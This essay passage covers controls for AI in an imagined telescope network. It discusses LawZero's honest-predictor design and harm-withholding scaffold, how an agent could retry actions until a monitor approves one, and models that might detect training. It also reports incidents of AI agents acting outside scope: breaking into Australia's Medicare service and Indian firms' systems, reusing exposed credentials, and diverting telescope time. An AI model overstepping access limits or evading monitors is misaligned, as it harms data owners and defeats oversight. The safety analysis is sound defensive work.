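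*Safety from Honesty* illustrates the rule with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one over another. A predictor with a hidden goal could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. Consequence invariance forbids this because the problem is symmetric around zero, so a predictor that forecasts 75% at 5 has to forecast 25% at −5. Steering towards 10 would require 75% at both.

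A predictor that steers the number towards 0 would obey the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. The researchers acknowledge this gap. They require the property only of the training process, since a half-trained network makes lopsided errors, and they concede that the property is hard to verify by testing a finished system from outside.

### Withholding an answer

A predictor with no stake in the outcome has no reason to avoid harm either. LawZero leaves that job to ordinary software around the Predictor, called the *scaffold*, which decides whether to release each answer. People first describe a harmful event in words. The scaffold then asks the Predictor how likely that event is if it releases the answer (p₁) and if it withholds it (p₀), and computes

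Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

The scaffold withholds an answer if Δ, the increase the answer would cause in the natural log of the odds of harm, reaches a threshold α. With α = 1, it withholds any answer that would multiply those odds by about 2.7 or more. Suppose the harm is that a partner's unpublished target list becomes public. An answer that raises the probability from 1% to 3% gives Δ = 1.12, so the scaffold withholds it. If the answer raises the probability only to 1.5%, Δ is 0.41 and the scaffold releases it.

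This scale measures relative changes, so the same threshold blocks an answer that raises a risk from one in a million to three in a million but releases one that raises a risk from 20% to 35% (Δ = 0.77). An operator would probably want a limit on absolute changes too.

Small increases can also add up. If ten answers each raised Δ by 0.5 and their effects accumulated, the odds of harm would grow by a factor of about 148, raising a risk of one in 1,000 to about 13%. The researchers therefore define a separate limit on the total risk from all answers, but leave how to divide it among single answers to future work. A telescope budget poses the same problem in a simpler form, because seconds of observing time are much easier to add up than risk.

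The method also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. For a question about how to make a poison, it usually is. But if the system calculates that an asteroid is on course for Earth, the scaffold might withhold the warning because publishing it could cause a panic. The researchers say that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

### Why training should rarely produce a dangerous predictor

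The scaffold relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimates harm would get its answers released. LawZero calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind this check would still raise the risk of the harmful event above the total limit. The central theorem of *Safety from Honesty* is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Imagine sorting all possible predictors into groups whose members have about the same overall error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are still random. C is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within a group. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either quantity directly. The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the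 result depends entirely on the reasons for thinking that R and C are small.

R should be small if serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The researchers imagine the Predictor as a safety check on a mental-health chatbot, with the harmful event being severe damage to 100 healthy users. To cause it, the check might have to approve a bad reply 100 times for each user, or 10,000 times in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers use this calculation only to convey the scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

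But that number depends almost entirely on errors being independent. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so a single misconception can affect thousands of answers. If 1% of predictors had failed to learn that constant flattery can harm a vulnerable person, each of them might make all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous share would be close to 1%. According to the paper's appendix, the estimate can fail in this way if dangerous errors lie along directions in which a network can vary widely without much effect on its training score. The estimate also doesn't apply to harm that takes only one error, such as giving away a password.

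C should be small if training does not select for dangerous predictors. To find them reliably, training would need a signal of how close it is to one, and consequence invariance withholds that signal. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared a feature that it rewards for another reason. LawZero suggests testing for this by checking whether measurements available during training, such as the size of each adjustment, can predict which networks are dangerous. Feedback from real use could also provide the missing signal if it leaked into training, as in the example of the five versions. Somebody could also choose the data so that even a perfect reasoner would give harmful answers, but the researchers assume this does not happen.

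Retraining an existing language model would be the easiest way to build a first version, but LawZero's design starts from scratch. An existing model has already learned to imitate people with goals, so dangerous predictors may be far more common at the start of retraining than among random networks. The researchers think an experiment with a retrained model could still give useful evidence about their approach.

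Experiments can refute these premises more easily than confirm them. If researchers trained many networks and found numerous dangerous ones with similar overall error, R would not be small. Finding none would prove little, because a rare type is easy to miss.

Even if both premises hold, the theorem covers only a predictor that steers towards harm by itself. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who use an honest predictor for harmful ends, an agent that somebody builds on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that accuracy and safety involve no trade-off, but also acknowledges that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The second statement is more useful for deciding what to connect to a telescope.

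### Evidence so far

LawZero's *Research*, a list of the organisation's work, includes no trained Scientist AI. The one experiment listed tests existing language models. The researchers either switched off part of a model's internal activity while it read a certain sentence or added random noise to that activity, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could all locate the disturbance, often without error. With a few examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

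In training, developers have used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model, and they sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model that can tell the two apart might work out whether it is in training, and one with hidden goals could then behave well only during training. This risk is a reason to want a system without hidden goals, but it isn't evidence that LawZero's method produces one.

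The paper proposes several direct tests. In one, researchers would ask a trained Predictor matched questions, such as whether a claim is true and whether a certain person would assert it, and check that the answers differ where they should. In others, they would rephrase or translate a question, or ask about its opposite, and check that the probabilities remain consistent. A small group could run such tests on a modest prototype. The results would show whether the system distinguishes facts from claims, but not whether dangerous predictors are rare.

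### Would agents outperform it?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems without agency, even if they are safe, will lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI system can at most double the speed of the whole process. As the system gets faster, waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the total time. BTSbot's automatic requests, for example, saved about a day of waiting for human scanners.

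Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose all objects brighter than some unknown cut-off are of one type and all fainter ones are of another, and an astronomer wants to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth of the range. This takes something like 1,000 spectra if the objects are chosen at random. If the astronomer always picks an object in the middle of the remaining range, each spectrum halves the range, and ten are enough. Real boundaries are blurry, and the gains are usually smaller. For some common experimental designs, Gwern puts the possible gain from adapting to earlier results at 50% or more. The essay also cites AlphaGo, a program that learned to predict the moves of human Go players and became better than any human only after it began playing against itself.

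The essay also gives what it calls a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can do and sometimes more, since the agent can always choose to only answer. This is sound as a claim about ability, if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But an observatory wants to know what a system will do with its options, and extra options give it more ways to go wrong.

The supernova classifier that never requested red objects shows that Gwern is partly right. Given the same five red spectra, one of them a supernova, a careful reasoner who began with no opinion about the supernova rate would estimate it at (1 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 29%. That is below the 30% for blue objects, so software that always requests the most probable supernovae would still never request red objects, even with an honest predictor.

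A predictor doesn't need goals to get out of this trap, however. One more red spectrum would move the estimate to 37.5% if the object were a supernova and to 25% if it weren't, while one more blue spectrum would barely move the well-established 30%. Ordinary code can set aside a few requests each night for the objects whose spectra would change the estimates most. Karnofsky answered this objection similarly in the text reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, suggesting that a tool can treat its data as fixed and explain which further data would help and why. People could then stop reviewing certain kinds of request once they had found the review unnecessary.

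LawZero also lets the system search databases and use other tools if each call serves to reduce the error on the current question, its result enters the Predictor only as data, and nobody trains the Predictor on the effects of its calls. If a trained component chooses the calls, it should be judged by how much the predictions improve. These conditions suit astronomy well, since astronomers learn by choosing where to look and can't experiment on stars. They could be more limiting in medicine or engineering, where a system learns much more by intervening.

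Gwern also describes trained systems that decide how long to think about each input, which examples to study next and how to design the next network, and argues that such learned choices tend to beat hand-written rules. If so, the scaffold's hand-written code would hold the system back, and its developers would be tempted to replace it with trained components. Each replacement would move some decisions out of readable code and into a network that people can't read.

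### An agent around a predictor

Turning a predictor into an agent also takes very little work, since somebody only has to add the one step that Karnofsky's tool leaves out. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* called this a natural progression. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question and, once the answers are reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned to do this without damage only through long experience, and there were still surprises. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, companies are making their systems more agentic because users want that and it makes business sense.

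The tool's own advice might also encourage people to give it more freedom to act. *Tools want to become agents* discusses what happens when somebody requests the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources at hand. Those resources include the AI system, which may be faster and more capable than any of the people involved, so a good plan might be to let it act. The system could recommend this without any wish for power, because it only needs to estimate accurately what works.

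LawZero's approach allows people to build agents, but it keeps the agency in separate code that people can read and audit, and it has the Predictor check each action for harm. An observatory's supernova classifier shows the benefit of this separation. Training the classifier to treat a missed supernova as twice as bad as a wasted spectrum puts that preference inside the network and distorts its probabilities. If astronomers instead leave the classifier accurate and set the request software to ask for a spectrum whenever the probability exceeds one third, they get the same trade-off from one line of code that next year's team can read and change.

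This works as long as the surrounding code stays simple. But the scaffold may also call an ordinary language model that proposes actions, with the Predictor approving or rejecting each one. LawZero especially promotes this use, as a way to monitor the most advanced agents from other developers. The theorem gives much less assurance here. Under the theorem, training doesn't search for the Predictor's errors, but an agent that keeps trying until it gets approval does. If the Predictor wrongly approved one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tried 10,000 different harmful actions would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The researchers list hostile questions among the problems they haven't covered. They also say that a definition of harm that withstood such pressure would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI systems safe.

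An independent predictor would still be a better check than a second copy of the agent, since it wouldn't share the agent's goals. The scaffold could also limit the number of attempts. With ten attempts, the chance in the same example drops to about 0.1%. The scaffold could also alert a person when an agent is refused many times.

### What a telescope network would gain

This approach would help the imagined observatory system most where a language model reads text or ranks targets. A Scientist AI would have no reason to write the label that makes a telescope turn, even if it could predict which label would do so. It would treat Circulars as claims of varying reliability. It could also refuse to answer if its answer seemed likely to cause a harm the operators had described.

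A plain five-way classifier would gain little from LawZero's training rule, because astronomers already train such networks on fixed sets of labelled images and don't reward them for what happens afterwards. Astronomers can adopt the most useful parts of the rule today by using only archived nights to choose between versions of the classifier and by keeping preferences in the request software.

Almost all of the outside limits would have to stay, because most of them protect against errors as well as bad motives. If software turned the system's answers into observation requests, each request would still need a command check, and the total would still need a budget. The override that keeps a telescope away from the Sun would matter just as much, since one wrong coordinate can cause damage and the theorem only covers harm that takes many coordinated errors. If every station had its own Predictor,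 the network would also depend on how several Predictors behave together, which has not been tested.

Restrictions on what the system reads might even become more important. If a predictor trained to estimate the truth of any statement had read a partner's unpublished target list, it would give accurate probabilities to anyone who asked whether a particular galaxy was on it. The scaffold could block such answers if someone had defined the leak as a harm. Leaving the list out of the system's data is simpler and doesn't require anyone to foresee the questions.

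The observatories might eventually relax the measures that exist only because a system could be trying to deceive them, such as keeping secret which labels astronomers will check. To do that safely, they would need evidence that a particular trained predictor has no hidden goals, and no test can yet provide that.

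## What can institutions add to technical limits?

Institutions can settle questions that a command check can't, such as what a system is for, whether somebody used it for that purpose and who is liable if it does damage. They can also force a company to disclose an incident. Most of this happens after the system has acted, though, and a written rule doesn't stop an agent whose account still allows the forbidden action. Rules help most when they specify the technical limits and make somebody responsible for maintaining them.

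### Deciding the scope

Astronomers already have a procedure for deciding what people may do with a shared telescope. Applicants for time on a large one submit a proposal that names the targets, the exposure times and the scientific question. A committee of other astronomers ranks the proposals, and the observatory gives its hours to the best of them. Popular telescopes receive requests for several times the hours available, so the committee turns down many good proposals.

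This committee can judge purposes, which software can't always check. The follow-up agent that used time meant for supernovae to collect training data for its own classifier broke no rule that software could check. If the agent's operators had asked, a committee could have refused the idea or approved it as a separate programme with its own hours. But a committee that meets once or twice a year can't follow what an agent does on a particular night.

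Observatories accept *target of opportunity* proposals for events that nobody can schedule. Astronomers describe a type of event in advance, such as a nearby supernova less than a day old, and state what will count as a trigger. If the committee approves the proposal, the astronomers may interrupt the telescope's programme when such an event occurs, without another review. This suits an AI agent well because people judge the purpose months ahead and the agent only has to match new objects to an approved description.

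Some institutional decisions can be turned directly into a check on commands. *Rubin Observatory Data Security Standards Implementation* (O'Mullane, Allbery and colleagues, 2023) describes the conditions that the observatory's two US funders, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, attached to its data. One of them limits where the telescope may point. The telescope normally turns with the stars, which keeps the stars sharp and turns satellites into streaks. If it stood still, satellites that stay above one part of the Earth would be sharp instead. The funders must therefore approve in advance any region where the telescope observes without following the stars. No part of the image may come within 2° of the belt where those satellites orbit, and the centre of the camera may not point between 1° and 9° north of the celestial equator.

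From Chile the belt appears about 5° north of the celestial equator, and the camera's field is about 3.5° across, so its centre has to stay almost 4° from the belt on either side. An engineer could write this check in a few lines of code, but no software could have worked out from observing the sky that the funders would want it.

Lawmakers set scope more loosely. The European Union's AI Act relies on a system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A use that the provider advertises therefore counts, even if the manual never mentions it. The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI safety components in water or electricity supply. Providers must build these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output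 and halt them with a stop button or similar control. Organisations that use them must follow the instructions and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene. An organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties.

This determines in advance who has to answer for a change of purpose, which no command check can do. It doesn't guarantee that the person with the stop button is paying attention, and the duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. The duties probably wouldn't apply to the imagined observatory system anyway, since telescopes are not on the high-risk list and the Act exempts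 AI built solely for research. They could well apply to a company that adapted the same software to monitor a power grid.

Developers also write rules for their own models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its public rulebook, the Model Spec, around faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that the model should serve what people value, within fixed boundaries, and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest evidence of what they value. Where the instructions don't cover a situation, the model has to use judgement. Microsoft published a draft code in September. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

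Microsoft and OpenAI have focused on different failures. Under Microsoft's rule, an agent would act correctly in every ScopeBench task by returning without the secret code. The rule helps less with the agent that deleted the credentials while tidying a folder, because nobody had given that agent a rule about the file. OpenAI's emphasis on intent covers that case if the model judges the intent correctly.

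Both documents describe how a model should behave, but neither enforces it. Microsoft has not yet used its draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. OpenAI's Model Spec had been public for two years when the company's experimental model entered the Medicare statistics service. Still, outsiders can test a model against a published rule. Once Microsoft adopts its code, if a Microsoft model returned with the secret in a ScopeBench run, that would breach the company's own policy, and customers could demand an explanation.

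### Granting the data

Permission to read an image usually comes with conditions on what the reader may do next. At the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs several large telescopes in Chile, a team whose proposal succeeds typically has exclusive access to its data for one year, according to slides by ESO's Patat. This rewards the team for writing the proposal and gives it time to publish first. The team can shorten or waive the period, and after it ends anybody may use the data.

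Suppose ESO teams let the imagined system read their images on the night they arrive. If the system then published a label for every new object, it could announce a team's discovery before the team had looked at the image. The team would want the system to read the images at once but publish the labels much later, so controlling read access isn't enough. Ordinary software can enforce the delay because each image has a date on which it becomes public, but the observatories have to agree that this date also applies to labels.

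Rubin Observatory's data policy, updated in February 2026, makes its alerts public but keeps the processed images and annual data releases proprietary for two years. During that time, only holders of "data rights" may use them. These are scientists at US institutions, scientists and students in Chile, and named individuals in other countries. They may share products derived from the data with anybody, as long as nobody could recreate the data from them. A label with one of five values easily meets that condition. A neural network trained on the images is a harder case, since it can retain details of its training data.

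The policy also lets holders share "limited target lists" so that colleagues elsewhere can observe a small sample of objects. An AI agent that sent requests to a telescope outside the policy would be sharing such a list one object at a time. People have to decide whether 500 objects a month still counts as limited. Once they choose a number, a running total like the one for observing time can enforce it.

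Rubin's funders also set a condition about secret satellites. The survey photographs the whole southern sky every few nights and its software flags everything that moves or changes, so its alerts could reveal the positions of spy satellites to the public within minutes. Aspen Public Radio's *This powerful space telescope could be a national secure risk* (2024), an interview with the journalist Ross Andersen, describes the arrangement between the observatory and the US government. O'Mullane and colleagues confirm it in the observatory's plan.

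Each image travels from Chile over an encrypted link to SLAC, a US national laboratory in California. Software there compares the new objects with satellite catalogues and withholds the alert for any match. It also withholds alerts for anything that moves faster than 10° a day against the stars and, as a form of denial by default, for anything whose speed it can't determine. The Moon moves about 13° a day, so the speed limit alone excludes nearly every satellite that orbits closer than the Moon. The remaining alerts go out at once, each with a small cut-out of the image around the object. The full images follow after 80 hours, or later if the funders ask.

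Astronomers get the whole image after the delay, and Andersen calls the arrangement an embargo rather than a redaction. The delay mainly prevents people from using the telescope to track a satellite in real time.

An AI system would need to work inside the secure facility to get full images from the same night. There it could learn the position of every secret satellite that crossed the field, so its labels would also need screening. Outside, it could use the public alerts within minutes but would get the full images more than three days late. Faster links or better models wouldn't shorten this embargo, because the funders imposed it deliberately. The embargo also applies to partners. Under Rubin Observatory's security plan for operations, the raw data go to a computing centre in France only after it ends.

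The plan's screening would suppress an alert about an unknown object that moves faster than 10° a day, but such an object could be an asteroid about to hit the Earth. O'Mullane and colleagues therefore require SLAC to send any candidate to the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for asteroid observations, during the embargo. A command check can't make a system report an asteroid, but an institution can require a named laboratory to do so and specify who receives the report.

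By the plan's estimate, these measures would cost about $4.4 million during construction and $12.1 million over ten years of operation, including $3.8 million for the satellite screening.

### Checking conduct

Once a system is running, someone has to check whether it stays within its scope. About half the advice in the industrial control guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is about this, and most of it would also apply to an observatory.

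Institutions can start before they buy the equipment. Makers of control equipment increasingly build AI into their products, sometimes with a permanent internet connection, and a buyer may not know. The agencies advise owners to write contracts that require the vendor to disclose these features, say where the models run and let the owner switch them off. The vendor should also tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or take an inappropriate action. Customers can't discover most such faults themselves, and without a clause requiring disclosure, a vendor might prefer to fix them silently.

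The agencies want every input and output logged under an identity that investigators can distinguish from a person's or an ordinary machine's. This is a problem at observatories. Only people with data rights may hold accounts on the platform that stores Rubin's data, so an astronomer's agent would presumably log in as the astronomer. If the agent then copied 40,000 images overnight, the log would show only that the astronomer had copied them.

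For systems that control equipment, the agencies recommend limiting what the AI does without human involvement, and they warn that a problem can escalate before an operator notices. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they advise adding points where a threshold or an independent sensor brings in a person. They also think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. The solar telescope at Ganyu roughly follows this advice, since a language model chooses its observations but fixed rules and hardware protect the instrument.

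The system at Ganyu would do less well on another recommendation, that owners set thresholds for returning to non-AI operation, for instance when the AI's performance drops. Its old control program takes over if the model stops responding, but not if the model responds promptly and makes a bad decision.

An observatory could add such a threshold with very little work. Suppose astronomers check 50 of a system's labels each week and normally find 4% of them wrong. They return to the old rules if six or more are wrong. If the error rate stayed at 4%, chance alone would trigger a return about once in 70 weeks. If it rose to 20%, the first weekly check would catch the rise about 95% of the time. A rise to 8% would take about five weeks to catch on average, and the system would label thousands of objects in the meantime. Someone must also still know how to run the telescope by the old rules. CISA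 and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI lose their manual skills, and they recommend training people to verify its output with other sensors.

All of this is voluntary, as the agencies say in a disclaimer, and no inspector visits plants to check whether their logs identify the AI.

The largest US developers have accepted something more definite, although it is also voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both dates implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in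 general.)

The auditors will therefore start a month before anybody has settled the standards they will audit against. Even so, an audit can find some problems before they cause harm. OpenAI blocked live internet access in its research environments only after the Australian breach. An auditor who had checked the network settings in May 2026 could have reported that experimental models could reach any website, without predicting what a model would do there. But auditors are unlikely to catch a single odd action among billions of training runs. The Accord also covers only the companies that build or supply the technology, while organisations of every kind connect it to their own accounts and data.

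The available evidence about those organisations is not reassuring. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders whose organisations use or are considering AI agents. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports the results:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| An agent has acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Very confident that agents have no more access than they need | 48.5% |
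| Give agents least-privilege access | 32.7% |
| Check permission at the moment an agent acts | 34.2% |
| Check permission through periodic policy reviews | 37.6% |
| Rely on the agent's standing permissions | 21.3% |

*Answers from 202 IT and security leaders; the survey's sponsor sells security products.*

At least 15.8% of respondents were very confident that their agents had no excess access even though they don't grant access by least privilege. That is at least about a third of the very confident group. Among organisations where an agent had overstepped, 29.2% (about 19% of the whole sample) reported a measurable effect such as exposed data or lost money.

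Cequence, a security company with a commercial interest in alarming answers, commissioned the survey, and each respondent decided what "intended scope" meant. The 65% is the share of organisations that had at least one mishap, so it can't be compared with the rates in ScopeBench or the coding tests, which count runs. A company with one mishap in a million actions counts the same as one with a mishap every day. A survey like this can't separate causes, so the report on it goes too far when it calls excess access the direct cause of the 65%. The gap between confidence and practice is harder to dismiss, since the same people answered both questions.

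### Responding to a breach

When OpenAI's model got into the Medicare statistics service in June 2026, nobody outside the company knew for almost three months. Information Age reconstructs the sequence from the emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the service | 0 |
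| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber authorities have been told | 92 |

OpenAI began looking back through its records only because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. IT-Online reports that the company then searched for other organisations its models might have affected. When it wrote to Services Australia, it used an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read that inbox once a day, so the email waited almost 36 hours.

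CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that no law had required OpenAI to report the breach. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologised at the same hearing, and White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* describes the apology as part of an effort to restore Australians' confidence.

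A duty to report would have shortened only part of the 83-day delay. India already requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. If a similar rule had bound OpenAI, Services Australia would have heard on about 12 August, 29 days sooner. The other 54 days passed before anybody at OpenAI noticed, so a deadline that starts with noticing would not have shortened them. Such a deadline could even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Noticing sooner takes monitoring that raises an alarm while the agent is still working, which OpenAI says it now has.

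The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations without publishing the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a report by a site that tracks AI incidents, quotes several. One is that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. Another is for protections for developers who report incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how Australian officials may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says the regulator would enforce standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country, with financial penalties not yet specified.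 The legislation is planned for 2027.

India found out in much the same way, when several AI developers volunteered that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. Its cyber agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory rated critical on 15 October. The agents had read business records containing personal and confidential information, using passwords and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed. None of the victims had noticed, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. CERT-In did not name the developers or the victims, and Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* adds that the agency did not disclose how many organisations or records were involved.

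India's cybersecurity agency advises developers to define which systems and actions are in scope for every task and "treat everything else as out of scope", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*. Network controls should enforce this, because instructions to the model are not enough. The software should automatically stop an agent that touches an outside system or finds credentials it wasn't given, and a person independent of the agent should be able to halt it. The automatic stop would probably have ended the Medicare incident early, since that model went on to read files and retrieve credentials after it got in. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* reports that agents repeatedly recovered the same exposed credential and used it in separate operations,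 which is another reason for an automatic stop.

CERT-In also advises organisations to keep their logs for at least 180 days. Services Australia learned of the breach after 83 days, so logs kept for 180 days would still have covered it, but logs deleted after 60 days would already have been gone.

*The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that a notice to the victim should identify which system was accessed, approximately when and how, the kinds of data involved, the steps taken to stop the access and the evidence preserved, and that it should separate established facts from uncertainties. OpenAI's email did fairly well on some of these points, explaining that the model had made the server run instructions sent through the public interface and offering supporting evidence. But a recipient who relied on its mistaken assurance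 about credentials might have left the exposed passwords unchanged. The article also warns that requiring developers to publish every anomaly in their tests could expose weaknesses before anyone had fixed them and might lead researchers to stop reporting mistakes. Prompt, confidential notice to the victim avoids most of these problems.

The most far-reaching Australian proposal is a "failure to prevent" offence, which the review asks officials to consider. It would apply to a company that develops an AI model which does harm, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would have to show that the precautions were inadequate, but not that anybody intended the harm, which would be nearly impossible to prove when a model looking for spending figures breaks into a server by itself. A court would have to decide which steps count as reasonable, and blocked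 internet access and automatic stops would be obvious candidates. The law could therefore push developers towards technical limits before any harm occurs.

Whether new laws would deter AI companies depends on the penalty. Bot Mutiny quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who argues in the Guardian that these companies are too rich for fines to matter and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. OpenAI faces no criminal penalties for the June breach. ABC News reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether it would have broken the new laws.

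The proposed offence targets companies that develop models, and an observatory would usually buy its model from one of them. If the observatory's engineers gave the model an account that could book telescopes, and the model booked a partner's entire night, the developer could reasonably say that it had not decided what the account allowed. The partners would have to settle that in the agreement they sign before connecting the telescopes.
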